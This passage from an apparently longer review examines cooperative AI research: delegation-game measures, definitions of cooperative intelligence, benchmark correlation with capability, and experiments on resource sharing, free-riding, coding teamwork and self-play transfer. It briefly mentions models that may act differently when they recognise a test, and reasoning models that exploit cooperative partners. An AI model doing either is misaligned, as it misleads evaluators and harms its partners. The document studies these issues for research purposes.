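In these replies, supporters rarely address the critics' claim that cooperation research leaves the balance between cooperation and general ability unchanged. Clifton and Martin come closest, since a good measure of cooperative intelligence would let a funder test the claim. The estimate of less than 1% suggests that safety research would do little damage to the timetable, but it doesn't show that a field achieves anything general progress wouldn't have achieved.

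Nobody in these exchanges gave a number for *X* either. Its value depends on how dangerous faster AI is and how much useful preparation people would do with an extra week, and supporters and critics disagree about both. A funder who thinks *X* is 2 and one who thinks it is 50 could agree about every measured effect of a project and still make opposite decisions.

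## Can cooperative ability be defined apart from individual ability?

A project can change the balance between cooperative and general ability only if the two differ. If cooperative ability just means doing well around others, then every gain in general ability is by definition a gain in cooperative ability. Researchers have proposed several definitions, some of which include much more general ability than others.

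### Delegation games

*Cooperation and Control in Delegation Games* (Sourbut, Hammond and Wood, 2024) tries to separate cooperative ability from individual ability mathematically. In a delegation game, several people ("principals") each have one AI agent that acts for them. In the paper's main example, two self-driving cars each choose between a motorway and a beach road on behalf of a passenger.

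Such a game can go wrong through a failure of control, when a car serves its own passenger badly, or through a failure of cooperation, when both cars take the motorway and slow each other down. Sourbut and colleagues trace each failure to either alignment (what the agents want) or capability (what they can do). A car might take the motorway because it ignores its passenger's love of scenery, or take the slower road because it miscalculated. Two cars might cause a jam because each wants the motorway to itself, or because they can't plan and communicate well enough to avoid it. This gives four measures, each running from 0 to 1:

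| | Control (one agent and its principal) | Cooperation (the agents together) |
|---|---|---|
| **Alignment** | Individual alignment: how closely the agent's preferences match its principal's | Collective alignment: how closely the agents' preferences match one another |
| **Capability** | Individual capability: how near the agent comes to its own best result, given what the others do | Collective capability: how much of the possible gain from working together the agents secure |

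The cars' payoffs show how the two capability measures work. A car gets a payoff of 6 on an empty motorway and 2 on an empty beach road. Sharing a road lowers each car's payoff by 3 on the motorway and by 2 on the beach road. Car 1's payoff is listed first.

| | Car 2 takes the motorway | Car 2 takes the beach road |
|---|---|---|
| **Car 1 takes the motorway** | 3, 3 | 6, 2 |
| **Car 1 takes the beach road** | 2, 6 | 0, 0 |

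Each car scores higher on the motorway whatever the other does, so two selfish and competent cars both take it and average 3. If only one took it, they would average 4, the highest average possible.

A car that always makes the better choice for itself has an individual capability of 1. A car that picks a road at random has a capability of 0.5, because its average result is halfway between its worst and best. Two such cars average 2.75.

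Collective capability (CC) then fixes how much the pair can be relied on to achieve:

guaranteed average = *E* + CC × (*B* − *S*)

*B* is the best possible average, here 4. *S* is the worst average among the outcomes in which neither car could gain by changing only its own choice, here 3. *E* is the worst average when the cars can make mistakes as large as their individual capability allows. It is 3 for competent cars and 2.75 for random ones.

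| | CC = 0 | CC = 0.5 | CC = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Individual capability 0.5** | 2.75 | 3.25 | 3.75 |
| **Individual capability 1** | 3 | 3.5 | 4 |

Moving along a row changes only how well the cars work together, and moving down a column changes only how well each chooses for itself. An evaluator can't tell from the result alone which has changed. A pair with an individual capability of 0.5 and a CC of 0.75 is guaranteed 3.5, and so is a pair with an individual capability of 1 and a CC of 0.5.

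The main theorem limits how far the people's average payoff can fall short of the best they could have had:

people's loss ≤ *M* + *r* × [(*S* − *E*) + (1 − CC) × (*B* − *S*)] + *R*

Inside the brackets, *S* − *E* is the loss from individual mistakes and the other term is the loss from failing to cooperate. *M* is the loss from misalignment between agents and their principals, and it is zero if every agent wants exactly what its principal wants. The factor *r* converts the agents' payoffs into the principals'. *R* covers cases where the agents' compromise gives some principals more weight than the principals' own payoffs would.

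Suppose the cars want exactly what their passengers want, on the same scale. Then *M* and *R* are zero and *r* is 1. If both capabilities are 0.5, the loss is at most 0.25 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.75, the gap between 4 and 3.25. In the original example, the passengers' preferences differ from their cars'. Car 1's passenger would rather go by the beach, and Sourbut and colleagues calculate an individual alignment of only one third for that car. *M* is therefore well above zero, and perfect cooperation between the cars would not guarantee a good result for the passengers.

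### How much the independence result proves

Sourbut and colleagues prove that any one of the four measures can take any value while the other three stay fixed. So it is logically possible for agents to get better at working together while each stays exactly as good at pursuing its own interests.

The proof for the two capability measures is very short. The payoffs describe the game, the capabilities describe how the agents play it, and nothing in the definitions stops one capability from changing without the other. The proof leaves open whether any training method raises only one of them. Strength and stamina, for example, can be defined separately, although most exercise improves both.

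Individual capability is also much narrower than general capability. In the car game, it is only the ability to pick the right road, and a car that scores 1 may be unable to write code. General skills can also raise the collective score. The paper gives poor planning and poor communication as examples of why capable agents might fail to cooperate. If a language model became better at planning and explaining its plans, two copies of it might score higher on collective capability with no change in individual capability, even though the improvement was general.

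Cooperative ability is more convincingly separate from individual ability when the improvement comes from outside the agents. Collective capability includes gains from commitments, communication, norms and institutions. A gate that admits one car at a time to the motorway would take the pair from 3 to 4 without either car learning anything. Sourbut and colleagues similarly argue that defecting is the only thing to do in a true prisoner's dilemma, and that players with better cooperative capabilities would not be facing one. For example, a pair that can make the conditional commitment described earlier is playing a different game.

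Measuring the two capabilities separately is harder than defining them. In the prisoner's dilemma, a player who cooperates with a cooperator earns 3 when it could have earned 5 by defecting. Judged by that game alone, its individual capability would be 0 because it chose the worse of its two options, even if it was keeping a sensible agreement. Sourbut and colleagues therefore conclude that an evaluator has to observe agents both alone and together.

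Even then, their simplest estimate gives only an upper limit. It divides the worst average that the agents reach together by the best. If the two cars sometimes both take the motorway and sometimes split up, the estimate is 3/4, but by the definition their collective capability is 0, because they can be relied on only to reach the selfish result. In tests on 100 randomly generated games for each of several sizes, alignment was far easier to estimate than capability. The problem is worse in real bargaining between language models, where there is no payoff table to work from.

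### Cooperative intelligence

Researchers use many definitions of cooperative intelligence and have not agreed on one. The forum post *Cooperative AI* defines it as the ability to reach one's own goals in ways that also raise social welfare, in many environments and with many kinds of partner. This definition, which the post's author finds most useful, doesn't separate individual from collective ability.

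Shane Legg and Marcus Hutter defined intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. *Evaluating Generalization Capabilities of LLM-Based Agents in Mixed-Motive Scenarios Using Concordia* (2025), which tests language models in simulated social situations, extends that definition to cooperation by adding a wide range of co-players and a focus on mutual gains. *Definition and properties to assess multi-agent environments as social intelligence tests* (2014) states more directly what such a definition implies, which is that a very sociable agent that performs poorly is not socially intelligent.

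A stronger agent can therefore score higher without being any more cooperative. Suppose a test has ten environments. Six are ordinary tasks that add 4 to social welfare only if the agent solves them. Four are prisoner's dilemmas with a partner who cooperates, where average welfare is 3 if the agent cooperates and 2.5 if it defects. A weak agent that solves three tasks and cooperates in all four dilemmas scores 24. A strong agent that solves all six tasks and defects every time scores 34. The strong agent reached its goals and raised welfare more, even though it exploited every partner.

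A defender could say that nobody means to include the ordinary tasks. The forum post's author thinks the term is best understood through social dilemmas, such as the prisoner's dilemma. The Concordia paper similarly restricts its tests to settings where an agent does well if and only if it can take advantage of opportunities for mutual gain. On the four dilemmas alone, the weak agent wins 12 points to 10.

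This restriction removes much of the problem, but general ability still affects which opportunities an agent finds. Suppose two agents each negotiate the same supply contract with the same partner, and both are honest and willing to accept any deal that benefits everyone. Three deals are possible, worth 2, 3 and 5 to each side, but seeing that the last is the best requires working through several pages of delivery costs. The agent that is better at arithmetic gets 5 and the other gets 3, though both cooperated fully. Crediting the difference to cooperation would mean counting arithmetic as a cooperative skill.

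The Cooperative AI Foundation defines cooperative intelligence more loosely on its website, as the skills required to promote cooperation between people, machines or organisations. This definition doesn't depend on performance, but it could still include arithmetic. The Foundation says that defining these skills needs more research.

### Properties instead of scenarios

Cecilia Elena Tilli, who runs research and grants at the Foundation, proposed in 2025 to stop measuring cooperation as one thing. In *Agent Properties for Safe Interactions*, she argues that more prisoner's dilemma experiments with language models are unlikely to help much. Results from simple games are easy to interpret but don't generalise to real situations, while complex games make it hard to tell cooperativeness from generic reasoning. Models react strongly to how a game is worded, and the famous games are probably in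 their training data. They may also behave differently when they recognise a test.

Tilli would break behaviour down into separate properties of the agent. Some studies would test how a given property affects the outcome when agents interact. For example, experiments have found that agents manage a shared resource more sustainably when they consider what would happen if everybody did the same. Other studies would measure how strongly a particular agent has the property, using many different tasks to separate it from the effects of reasoning ability and wording. Researchers could then track how the property changes as models become more capable.

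The list came out of a workshop in 2025 and has 27 properties in five clusters. Tilli notes that many of them can be considered either as capabilities or as propensities, but she doesn't sort the clusters that way. They fall out roughly as follows:

| Cluster | Examples | Type | Reason |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fundamental motivational drivers | altruism, spite, impartiality, patience | Mostly disposition | They concern what the agent wants, and a weak agent can be as spiteful as a strong one |
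| Modelling itself and others | predicting others' responses, judging who can be trusted | Mostly capability | They concern how accurate the agent's beliefs are; only its default assumptions about strangers are closer to a disposition |
| Communication and commitments | credibility, persuasiveness, deception, keeping promises | Mixed | Persuading takes skill, while keeping a costly promise depends mainly on willingness |
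| Normative intelligence and behaviour | recognising norms, following them, punishing violations | Mixed | An agent can understand a norm perfectly and ignore it |
| Strategic intelligence and behaviour | finding equilibria, judging coalitions, spotting gains for everyone | Mostly capability | Most of them are reasoning; whether the agent bothers to look for shared gains is partly a disposition |

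The motivational drivers are the easiest to define apart from general ability. An agent that gives up 2 units so that a stranger gains 5 is being altruistic, however good it is at mathematics, provided it understands the trade. The strategic cluster is the hardest to define separately, because working out what rational players would do is reasoning about a particular subject, and a model that improves at it may well improve at other reasoning.

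The mixed clusters need to be analysed property by property, and some properties need to be divided further. In Tilli's list, trustworthiness includes keeping commitments even to one's own disadvantage, which is a disposition, and avoiding commitments one may be unable to keep, which takes some ability to foresee trouble. She also distinguishes an agent that follows a norm to escape the consequences of breaking it from one that would follow it anyway. The first needs to estimate when it is likely to be caught, so its behaviour may change as its estimates improve.

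A property that is separate from general ability isn't necessarily good. Tilli doesn't claim that the properties on her list are desirable, and the Cooperative AI Foundation says punitiveness can support cooperation in one context and contribute to conflict in another.

She is also unsure how much depends on choosing the right properties. If researchers leave out or misdefine an important one, earlier results might become useless. She would therefore still use simulated scenarios to check whether agents with known properties interact as predicted. *Agent Properties for Multi-Agent Safety*, a later conference version of the proposal, adds a distinction between properties that an evaluator can observe in one agent alone and those that appear only in relation to other agents. Sourbut and colleagues reach a similar conclusion, that one has to watch agents both alone and with others.

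### Cooperation by mistake

Tilli's most important warning is about what she calls strategic incompetence. She writes that current language models are not very strategic or goal-directed, so a model may cooperate without any strategic intention. An evaluator who takes this as a sign of good character will be falsely reassured. The cooperation may stop once the model, or its successor, can work out that defecting is to its advantage.

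The problem affects the delegation-game measures too. Suppose two models always cooperate in the prisoner's dilemma because neither understands the payoffs. They average 3, the best possible result, while the selfish result is 1. Their collective capability is therefore (3 − 1)/(3 − 1) = 1, a perfect score. Two models that understood the game and reached 3 through an enforceable agreement would get the same score. The measure can't distinguish the pairs because it depends only on the welfare they achieve. Only a test of individual capability would reveal that the first pair don't understand the game.

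An evaluator can also make the opposite mistake and judge a willing agent uncooperative when it can't manage the task. *More Capable, Less Cooperative?* (2026) describes a way to tell failures of cooperation from failures of competence. The experimenters told agents to maximise the group's revenue, and sharing information neither helped nor hurt the agent that shared it. When the experimenters automated the fulfilment of information requests, several widely used models performed almost optimally, so they evidently understood the rest of the task. When the same models had to fulfil requests themselves, they withheld information. Their main problem was cooperation, and a small bonus for sharing helped. Other models lacked competence and did better with step-by-step protocols.

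This works well where an evaluator can automate one part of the task. It is harder in a negotiation, where the same sentences reflect both how well the model understands the other side's position and whether it chooses to be fair to them. A rough check is to ask the model which move would earn it more. A model that correctly answers "defect" and then cooperates is less likely to be cooperating out of confusion, although it may have recognised that it was being tested.

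### Which definitions keep general ability out

Dispositions can be separated most clearly from individual ability. One can define what it means for an agent to be less spiteful or more faithful to its promises without referring to its intelligence, as long as it understands the choice it faces. Experiments are needed to determine whether developers can change such traits without changing anything else.

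Collective capability, as Sourbut and colleagues define it, is separate from skill at pursuing one's own interests, but it can still include planning, language and other general skills. It is closest to fully separate from individual ability when the gain comes from a rule or a device, such as the motorway gate. The answer differs across the property list, which includes both altruism and equilibrium-finding.

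The welfare-based definition includes general ability in cooperative ability. A funder who used it to judge projects would count a larger model as progress in cooperative AI, and would have little reason to fund anything else. The definition is more useful if the funder compares only agents of equal general ability. In the contract example, the agent that got 5 would then be compared with others equally good at arithmetic, and 5 might be an ordinary score.

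## Do cooperation scores rise with general capability?

Researchers need a measure of general ability to compare agents that are equal in it. The measure also helps test the critics' claim that ordinary development would bring the same gains in cooperation. If cooperation scores stay flat or fall as models improve, raising them requires direct work on cooperation.

### A test for safety benchmarks

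Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024), in *Safetywashing*, checked whether benchmarks for AI safety measure anything apart from general capability. A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks on which researchers score and compare models, and "safetywashing" means presenting gains in general capability as progress on safety. Their method has three steps:

1. Collect many models' scores on benchmarks of general ability. For their main results, Ren and colleagues used 26 chat models and 12 benchmarks, covering mathematics, common sense and medical knowledge, among other things. They rescaled each benchmark to the same average and spread, so that none counted for more just because its scores varied more.
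2. Combine the benchmarks into one capability score. A technique called principal component analysis finds the weighted sum of benchmark scores on which the models differ most. This one number captured 70.8% of the variation across the 12 benchmarks. Mixtral 8x22B scored 4.85, near the top, while the tiny Qwen-1.5 0.5B scored −7.56.
3. Score the same models on a safety benchmark, arranged so that higher means safer, and calculate the Spearman correlation between safety and capability. This statistic compares only the order of the models. It is 1 if both scores put them in the same order, −1 if the orders are opposite, and close to 0 if they are unrelated.

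This invented example has five models and two cooperation tests. One tests skill, such as finding the best deal in a complicated negotiation, and the other tests disposition, such as whether a model keeps a promise that has become disadvantageous. Rank 1 is best.

| Model | General capability | Skill test | Disposition test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 3 | 3 | 5 |
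| D | 4 | 5 | 1 |
| E | 5 | 4 | 3 |

With *n* models and no ties, the correlation is

1 − 6 × (sum of squared rank differences) / (*n* × (*n*² − 1))

For the skill test, the squared differences from the capability ranks are 1, 1, 0, 1 and 1, which add up to 4, so the correlation is 1 − 24/120 = 0.8. For the disposition test, the squared differences are 9, 0, 4, 9 and 4, which add up to 26, so the correlation is 1 − 156/120 = −0.3.

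Ren and colleagues express correlations as percentages and count anything below 40% as low. The general benchmarks had an average correlation of 67.5% with one another. By these standards, the invented skill test is hard to tell apart from a test of general ability, and the disposition test measures something else. But these results come from only five models. If the models' order on the disposition test were random, a correlation of 0.3 or more in either direction would occur about two times in three. A random order on the skill test would produce a correlation of 0.8 or higher about one time in fifteen.

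### What the test found

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks they examined mostly track general capability. The benchmarks they discuss cover alignment, ethics, bias, truthfulness, the supervision of advanced systems, and security, but none is a cooperation benchmark.

Their ethics results come closest. ETHICS, which tests whether a model recognises everyday moral norms, had a correlation of 82.2% with capability. MACHIAVELLI, which measures harmful and power-seeking behaviour in text adventure games, had a correlation of −49.9%. A test of sycophancy, the tendency to repeat back the answer a user prefers, had a correlation of −66.8%. Higher scores mean safer behaviour, so the more capable chat models tended to be more sycophantic.

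Ren and colleagues suggested that scores on tests of moral knowledge may correlate with capability while scores on tests of disposition may not, but they warned against relying on that distinction without measuring the correlation. They also count negative correlations as low, which is reasonable if the worry is that a company will present a bigger model as a safer one. For a funder, the difference between −66.8% and zero matters. A correlation of −66.8% suggests that ordinary progress is making the problem worse, so work that only kept it from getting worse would already help.

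The scoring method also affects whether a property appears to rise with capability. Ren and colleagues examined two measures of calibration, which is how well a model's confidence matches its accuracy. In chat models, the Brier score had a correlation of 95.5% with accuracy, while the other measure had a correlation of 20.1%. The Brier score reflects accuracy as well as calibration, so a more accurate model gets a better score even if it is no better calibrated. Many cooperation tests similarly measure willingness to cooperate and competence together.

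One remedy is to score ability and attitude separately. A 2025 set of questions by Caspar Oesterheld and colleagues, which the Cooperative AI Foundation cites among tests of single properties, does this for decision theory, the study of how an agent should choose. The questions cover "Newcomb-like" problems, such as a prisoner's dilemma against a near copy of oneself, who will probably make the same choice. Working out the payoffs takes ability. Decision theorists disagree about whether the copy's likely choice is a reason to cooperate, so a model's answer on that point shows its attitude. An evaluator with both scores can check whether models' attitudes shift as their ability grows.

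### Managing a shared resource

The clearest evidence that cooperation scores rise with capability comes from a simulation called GovSim. Piatti, Jin and colleagues (2024), in *Cooperate or Collapse*, gave five agents, all running on the same language model, a shared resource to manage for twelve months. In one version, the agents fish in a lake that holds up to 100 tons. Each month they choose their catches privately, see what everyone took, and talk. The remaining fish then double, up to the 100-ton limit. The agents can each take 10 tons a month indefinitely, but if they take more, the stock shrinks, and below 5 tons it collapses. The other versions, about sheep on a pasture and factories on a river, use the same arithmetic.

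Each model played 15 times, five in each version. GPT-4o made the resource last the full year in 8 of the 15 runs, Claude 3 Opus in 7, GPT-4-turbo in 6, Qwen-110B in 3 and GPT-4 in 1. Eight other models, including GPT-3.5 and Llama-3-70B, never did, and their runs lasted less than two months on average.

Piatti and colleagues then gave the models four reasoning tests of 150 problems each, using the same scenarios. The models had to predict how the stock would change, choose a sustainable catch alone, and work out the sustainable limit. In the fourth test, they also had to form their own beliefs about what the others would take. A straight-line fit on each test's scores explained between 69% and 92% of the variation in how long the models' groups survived. The best predictor was choosing a sustainable catch alone, which involves no cooperation.

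This looks much like the skill test in the invented example, but the evidence has two weaknesses. The reasoning tests are about GovSim itself, so they are direct evidence that survival depends on understanding the game, but only indirect evidence that it depends on general ability. Also, most of the weaker models lasted about a month, so the fitted lines depend heavily on the few that did better.

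Piatti and colleagues also changed the results without changing the model. They added a newcomer to an established group of four GPT-4o agents and instructed it to maximise its own profit. The share of runs that lasted the year fell from 53% to 33%. The newcomer was as capable as the others, so the fall came from its goal.

In another experiment, Piatti and colleagues added one sentence to each agent's memory, stating that if everyone took more than a certain amount, the resource would shrink the next month. Groups then survived four months longer on average. The researchers attribute this to the agents asking "What if everybody does that?", a familiar moral test. But the sentence also gave the agents the sustainable limit, which weaker models struggled to calculate. The improvement may therefore have come from knowing the limit, from better motives, or from both.

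### Reasoning models that keep their tokens

Other experiments suggest the opposite. In a public goods game, each player receives tokens and decides how many to put into a common pool. The organisers multiply the pool and share it equally, so the group earns the most if everyone contributes, but each player earns more by holding back. Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, had seven copies of a model play 15 rounds, with 20 tokens per player per round and a multiplier of 1.6. If all seven share one pool, a player who contributes a token gets back 1.6/7, or about 0.23 tokens. Each round, players also chose between a group whose members could reward or punish one another and one whose members could not.

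Researchers compared traditional language models with reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. They counted a player as free-riding in a round if it contributed 5 tokens or fewer.

| Model | Type | Average contribution (out of 20) | Free-riding |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.3-70B | Traditional | 18.7 | 0% |
| GPT-4o | Traditional | 13.7 | 0% |
| o1-preview | Reasoning | 9.2 | 51% |
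| o1-mini | Reasoning | 5.4 | 69% |
| o3-mini, low effort | Reasoning | 9.3 | 7% |
| o3-mini, medium effort | Reasoning | 11.1 | 0% |
| o3-mini, high effort | Reasoning | 12.6 | 30% |

The two other traditional models, DeepSeek-V3 and GPT-4o-mini, contributed more than 14 tokens on average and never free-rode. The reasoning models often justified their choices with game theory. For example, o1-mini wrote that contributing nothing would maximise its payoff because the group it had joined could not punish anyone. This resembles the ten-round prisoner's dilemma, in which players who can reason back from the last round decide not to cooperate.

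*Corrupted by Reasoning* doesn't show that more reasoning always means less cooperation. Average contributions by o3-mini rose with reasoning effort, even though free-riding was most common at high effort. The results for o1-preview and for o3-mini at high effort come from single runs, because more runs would have cost too much. The best-supported contrast is between o1-mini and the traditional models, which played five runs each.

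*Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (2025) describes a similar pattern in groups of four that combined GPT-4o with o1, a more capable reasoning model from the same company. Explicit reasoning reduced cooperation and the punishment of those who broke norms. Groups with reasoning models earned less over repeated rounds, even when only some of the players were reasoning models.

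These results suggest that, at least for the models of 2024 and early 2025, training that improved performance on mathematics and coding could reduce willingness to cooperate. If so, work on models' disposition to cooperate contributed something that general capability progress did not. But comparing two types of model is much coarser than ranking dozens of models on a capability score, and developers also trained the two types differently in ways unrelated to reasoning.

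### When helping costs nothing

*More Capable, Less Cooperative?*, discussed earlier, comes closer to the test in *Safetywashing*. It tested eight models in groups of ten agents, with every agent in a group running on the same model. Each group had 20 rounds to complete tasks that required information held by other agents. The paper compared each group's output with the model's rating on Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers.

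The correlation between cooperation scores and general capability was close to zero, at 0.16 on the ordinary measure and 0.08 on Spearman's. OpenAI's o3 reached 17% of the best possible output, while the weaker o3-mini reached 50%. Gemini 2.5 Pro did best, with 79%.

A near-zero correlation across eight models doesn't rule out a strong relationship. By the usual approximation, the 95% confidence interval around 0.16 runs from about −0.6 to 0.8. Arena ratings are also an imperfect measure of general capability. Ren and colleagues found that the ratings correlated only 62.1% with their own capability score, which could partly explain the near-zero result.

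The experiment's separate scores for willingness and competence are more informative. The willingness test automated requests for information and left the agents to decide whether to share it. In that test, o3 reached 15% of the best possible output and Gemini 2.5 Pro reached 99%. The competence test automated the sharing, and o3 reached 95% and Gemini 89%. Across all eight models, the two scores had a Spearman correlation of about −0.5, so the more competent models tended to be less willing to share. With only eight models, this could be chance.

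One result also casts doubt on how cleanly the method separates the two. In the ordinary game, o3-mini answered about 95% of requests honestly, but its output fell to 17% of the maximum when the software made the requests. Unwillingness alone can hardly explain the drop, because the model had been willing before. The automatic requests may have confused it or changed how it interpreted the game.

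### Newer models

The most extensive recent comparison, *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation* (Affonso, 2026), covers 25 models from seven developers and 38 standard games. The models performed fairly similarly on coordination and strategic reasoning, but their cooperation rates in games such as the prisoner's dilemma ranged from 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano to 71.5% for Claude Opus 4.6. A model's developer explained more of this variation than its size, generation or reasoning capability did.

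Cooperation rose from 8% to 57% over four versions of Google's small, fast Gemini models, but among OpenAI's small models it fell from 50% for GPT-4o Mini to 1.5% for GPT-5 Nano. The larger GPT-5.4 cooperated 48% of the time, so capability alone doesn't explain the decline. Anthropic's larger models cooperated about 70% of the time and its budget models about 40%, so cooperation seems to rise with capability within that company's models.

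Part of that last gap may come from who the models played against. Sixteen models, mostly cheaper ones, played one another as well as fixed strategies, while the nine frontier models played only fixed strategies and had one trial per combination. A model that often plays against GPT-5 Nano will have less reason to cooperate than one that doesn't.

How often a model cooperates depends heavily on its partner. *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation* (2026) reports that Claude 4.6 Sonnet, Gemini 3 and GPT 5.2 cooperated about 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with extortionate ones. They also cooperated more with partners of good reputation. A single cooperation score is therefore hard to compare with a capability score unless all the models face the same partners.

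Models with the same overall cooperation rate may also cooperate for different reasons. In ten-round games, Claude Opus 4.6 cooperated 57% of the time in the last round, when its partner could no longer retaliate. Gemini 3 Pro cooperated more than half the time through the ninth round but never in the tenth. Affonso suggests that the Claude models value cooperation for its own sake, but concedes that they may not have reasoned back from the last round. They may therefore have cooperated by mistake, the problem Tilli raised.

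*Identity, Incentives, and Cooperative Behavior for AI* (2026) examines motives more directly by varying the situation. GLM, a family of open-weight models, gave more credits and better tasks to models unlike itself when other models could see its actions, so part of its generosity was strategic. Claude Fable 5.1 was highly cooperative towards nearly every partner even in the baseline condition. It valued credits for other models as highly as its own, usually accepted tasks it liked less if that improved the overall allocation, and let itself be shut down so that its partner could continue. The experimenters concluded that reasons other than strategic advantage explained most of this behaviour.

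A single model can't establish a trend, but Fable 5.1 shows that advanced reasoning doesn't always produce free-riders. It seems more likely that general capability lets a model cooperate or exploit others, and that its developer's later training largely determines which it does. The Cooperative AI Foundation similarly expects current models' propensities to reflect mainly their training to be helpful and harmless. It therefore doubts that researchers can learn much from these propensities about future agents trained for other purposes.

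### Two coding agents and one

Cooperation among coding agents is easier to judge because their code can be tested. *CooperBench* (2026), by researchers at Stanford University, covers more than 650 software tasks in four programming languages. In each task, two agents divide the work, making changes that are likely to conflict, and can message each other while they edit. The experimenters then merge and test the code.

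Stanford HAI's article *AI Coding Agents Fail at Teamwork* (2026) reports that the best coding agents lost nearly half their capability when they worked in pairs, and that a single agent with the same total workload did better. The gap was widest on tasks of medium difficulty, and letting agents message each other made almost no difference. One agent warned its partner that adding a section would cause a conflict, and the partner replied that it would add the whole section anyway. Agents also left questions unanswered and broke promises.

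Diyi Yang, the study's senior author, concluded that the bottleneck in collaboration is social intelligence, not coding skill. The result shows that strong individual ability isn't enough for good teamwork, but teamwork scores could still rise with ability. Suppose one model solves 40% of the tasks alone and 20% in a pair, and a stronger model solves 80% alone and 40% in a pair. Each loses half its score in a pair, yet the stronger model's paired score is twice as high. If every model lost half its score this way, individual and team scores would be perfectly correlated.

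The Stanford researchers recommend training agents with rewards for coordination, along with contract-like agreements and regular checks on whether their code still fits together. Companies have their own reasons to improve this kind of teamwork.

### What a correlation across models cannot show

A correlation between cooperation and capability scores does not show whether research on either one improves the other. Larger models probably spell Welsh place names better than smaller ones, so scores on a spelling test would rise with capability, but training a model on Welsh place names would not improve its coding. Similarly, general ability might raise a model's GovSim score even if training it to score higher on GovSim would not increase its general ability.

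A low correlation also doesn't prove that research on a property will leave general capabilities unchanged. Suppose models of every size are equally likely to keep their promises, so the correlation is zero. If a team then found a way to make a model keep its promises more often by training it to plan further ahead, the method would improve its coding too.

The correlation between cooperation scores and general capability is better evidence of how much the scores would improve anyway than of how much general capability cooperation research would add. Measuring what the research adds requires training experiments. If a score has risen steadily with ordinary progress, a funder can expect much of the next improvement without paying for it. Ren and colleagues similarly think safety research should concentrate on problems that will persist as models grow. By that standard, the case for funding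 work is weaker for GovSim-style resource management than for free-riding, where more capable models have sometimes done worse.

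## Does training on games and negotiation improve general reasoning?

Several groups have trained language models on games and then tested them on mathematics, science or coding to see whether the skills transfer. They usually use self-play, in which a model improves by playing with or against copies of itself.

*SPIRAL* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2025), the best-known of these experiments, trained small language models on three games, one of them a negotiation, and the models became better at mathematics. This looks a lot like what critics of cooperative AI fear. The Cooperative AI Foundation helped pay for the work, along with the US defence research agency DARPA, several companies and others.

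### How a model learns by playing itself

All three games have two players. Tic-tac-toe has its usual rules. Kuhn poker uses only a jack, a queen and a king; each player holds one card, neither sees the third, and they bet, call or fold. In Simple Negotiation, the players hold resources such as wood and gold, which they value differently, and propose trades. Training repeats four steps:

1. A program describes the position in words and prompts the model to move. The same model plays both sides, and the prompt tells it which side it is on.
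2. The model writes out its reasoning and then its move. The program applies the move and prompts the model again as the other player.
3. When the game ends, the winner receives a reward of 1 and the loser −1, or both receive 0 for a draw. Nobody grades the reasoning or the individual moves.
4. The training algorithm adjusts the model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. Broadly, the winner's responses become more likely and the loser's less likely.

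One side often has an advantage, such as moving first in tic-tac-toe. Liu and colleagues therefore keep a running average *b* of the rewards for each side in each game, and compare every new reward *R* with it:

*b* ← 0.95 × *b* + 0.05 × *R*

weight of the adjustment = *R* − *b*

If the first player has been averaging 0.4 and wins, *b* rises to 0.43 and the weight is 0.57. If the second player has been averaging −0.4 and wins, *b* rises to −0.33 and the weight is 1.33, so the unexpected win counts more than twice as much.

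Self-play doesn't require people to write problems or check answers, and the opponent improves whenever the model does. Throughout self-play training, Liu and colleagues' model won just over half its games against its own version from 16 steps earlier. When they instead trained a model against a fixed opponent, Google's Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite, its win rate rose from 0% to 62.5%. They concluded that it was learning to exploit the opponent's habits more than to reason.

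After training, they tested the models on eight benchmarks unrelated to the games. Six cover mathematics, including competition problems, and two cover general reasoning through graduate-level science questions and questions from many academic subjects.

### What SPIRAL improved

The table gives each model's average score on the eight benchmarks, in percent. The number before "B" is the model's size in billions of parameters. A "base" model has learned to predict text but has had little or no training in following instructions. The middle column is a baseline in which the model imitated 25,000 winning games played by a larger model.

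| Model | Untrained | Imitating expert games | Self-play on three games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B-Base | 34.0 | 39.7 | 44.5 |
| Qwen3-8B-Base | 39.5 | 46.1 | 49.6 |
| Octothinker-8B-Base | 25.8 | 27.0 | 33.8 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 23.9 | 25.0 | 25.9 |
| DeepSeek-Distill-Qwen-7B | 60.4 | 58.3 | 61.8 |

The gain for the smallest Qwen model is unlikely to be luck. Liu and colleagues repeated the run with three random seeds, and each self-play score was within about half a point of the 44.5 average, compared with 39.6 for imitation. Doubling the number of expert games didn't improve the imitation result.

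The gains are much smaller for models that developers had already trained further. Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct gained only 2 points, even though it had plenty of room to improve. The DeepSeek model, which had already learned from a strong reasoning model, gained 1.4. An instruction-trained version of Qwen3-4B gained about 1 point based on its eight individual scores, although the averages printed in the paper imply nearly 2. These three models are the better guide to what a company would gain, because commercial models all get extensive further training.

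Part of the gain for base models may come from learning to follow the rules. Before training, the games lasted an average of 1.7 moves. Tic-tac-toe can't be won in fewer than five, so many games must have ended in an illegal move or an unreadable answer. By the end of training, they lasted 9.6 moves. A model that learns to finish its reasoning and present an answer properly will score better on almost any test. But this can't explain the whole gain, because the models that trained at poker against fixed opponents also learned the rules, yet they scored 33.4 after training against Gemini and 29.6 after training against a Mistral model, both below the untrained model's 34.0.

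Other researchers have found a smaller effect. In *Stratagem*, Feng, Yin and colleagues (2026) ran SPIRAL's official code on Qwen3-4B-Base. The average score on the same eight benchmarks rose from 33.1 to 37.5, less than half the original gain. The score on one mathematics competition stayed at 10%, and on another it fell from 50% to 45%. These competitions are short, so one problem is worth about 3 points on the first and 2.5 on the second.

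The rerun may also have had much less computing power. Feng and colleagues report about 30 GPU-hours for a training run, while SPIRAL's original run took about 200 GPU-hours (eight chips for about 25 hours) on faster chips. So the rerun confirms that there is an effect but leaves its size uncertain. In the rerun, the model's score also rose from 67.9% to 77.4% on HumanEval, a set of short programming tasks that was not among the original tests.

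### An earlier experiment with a word game

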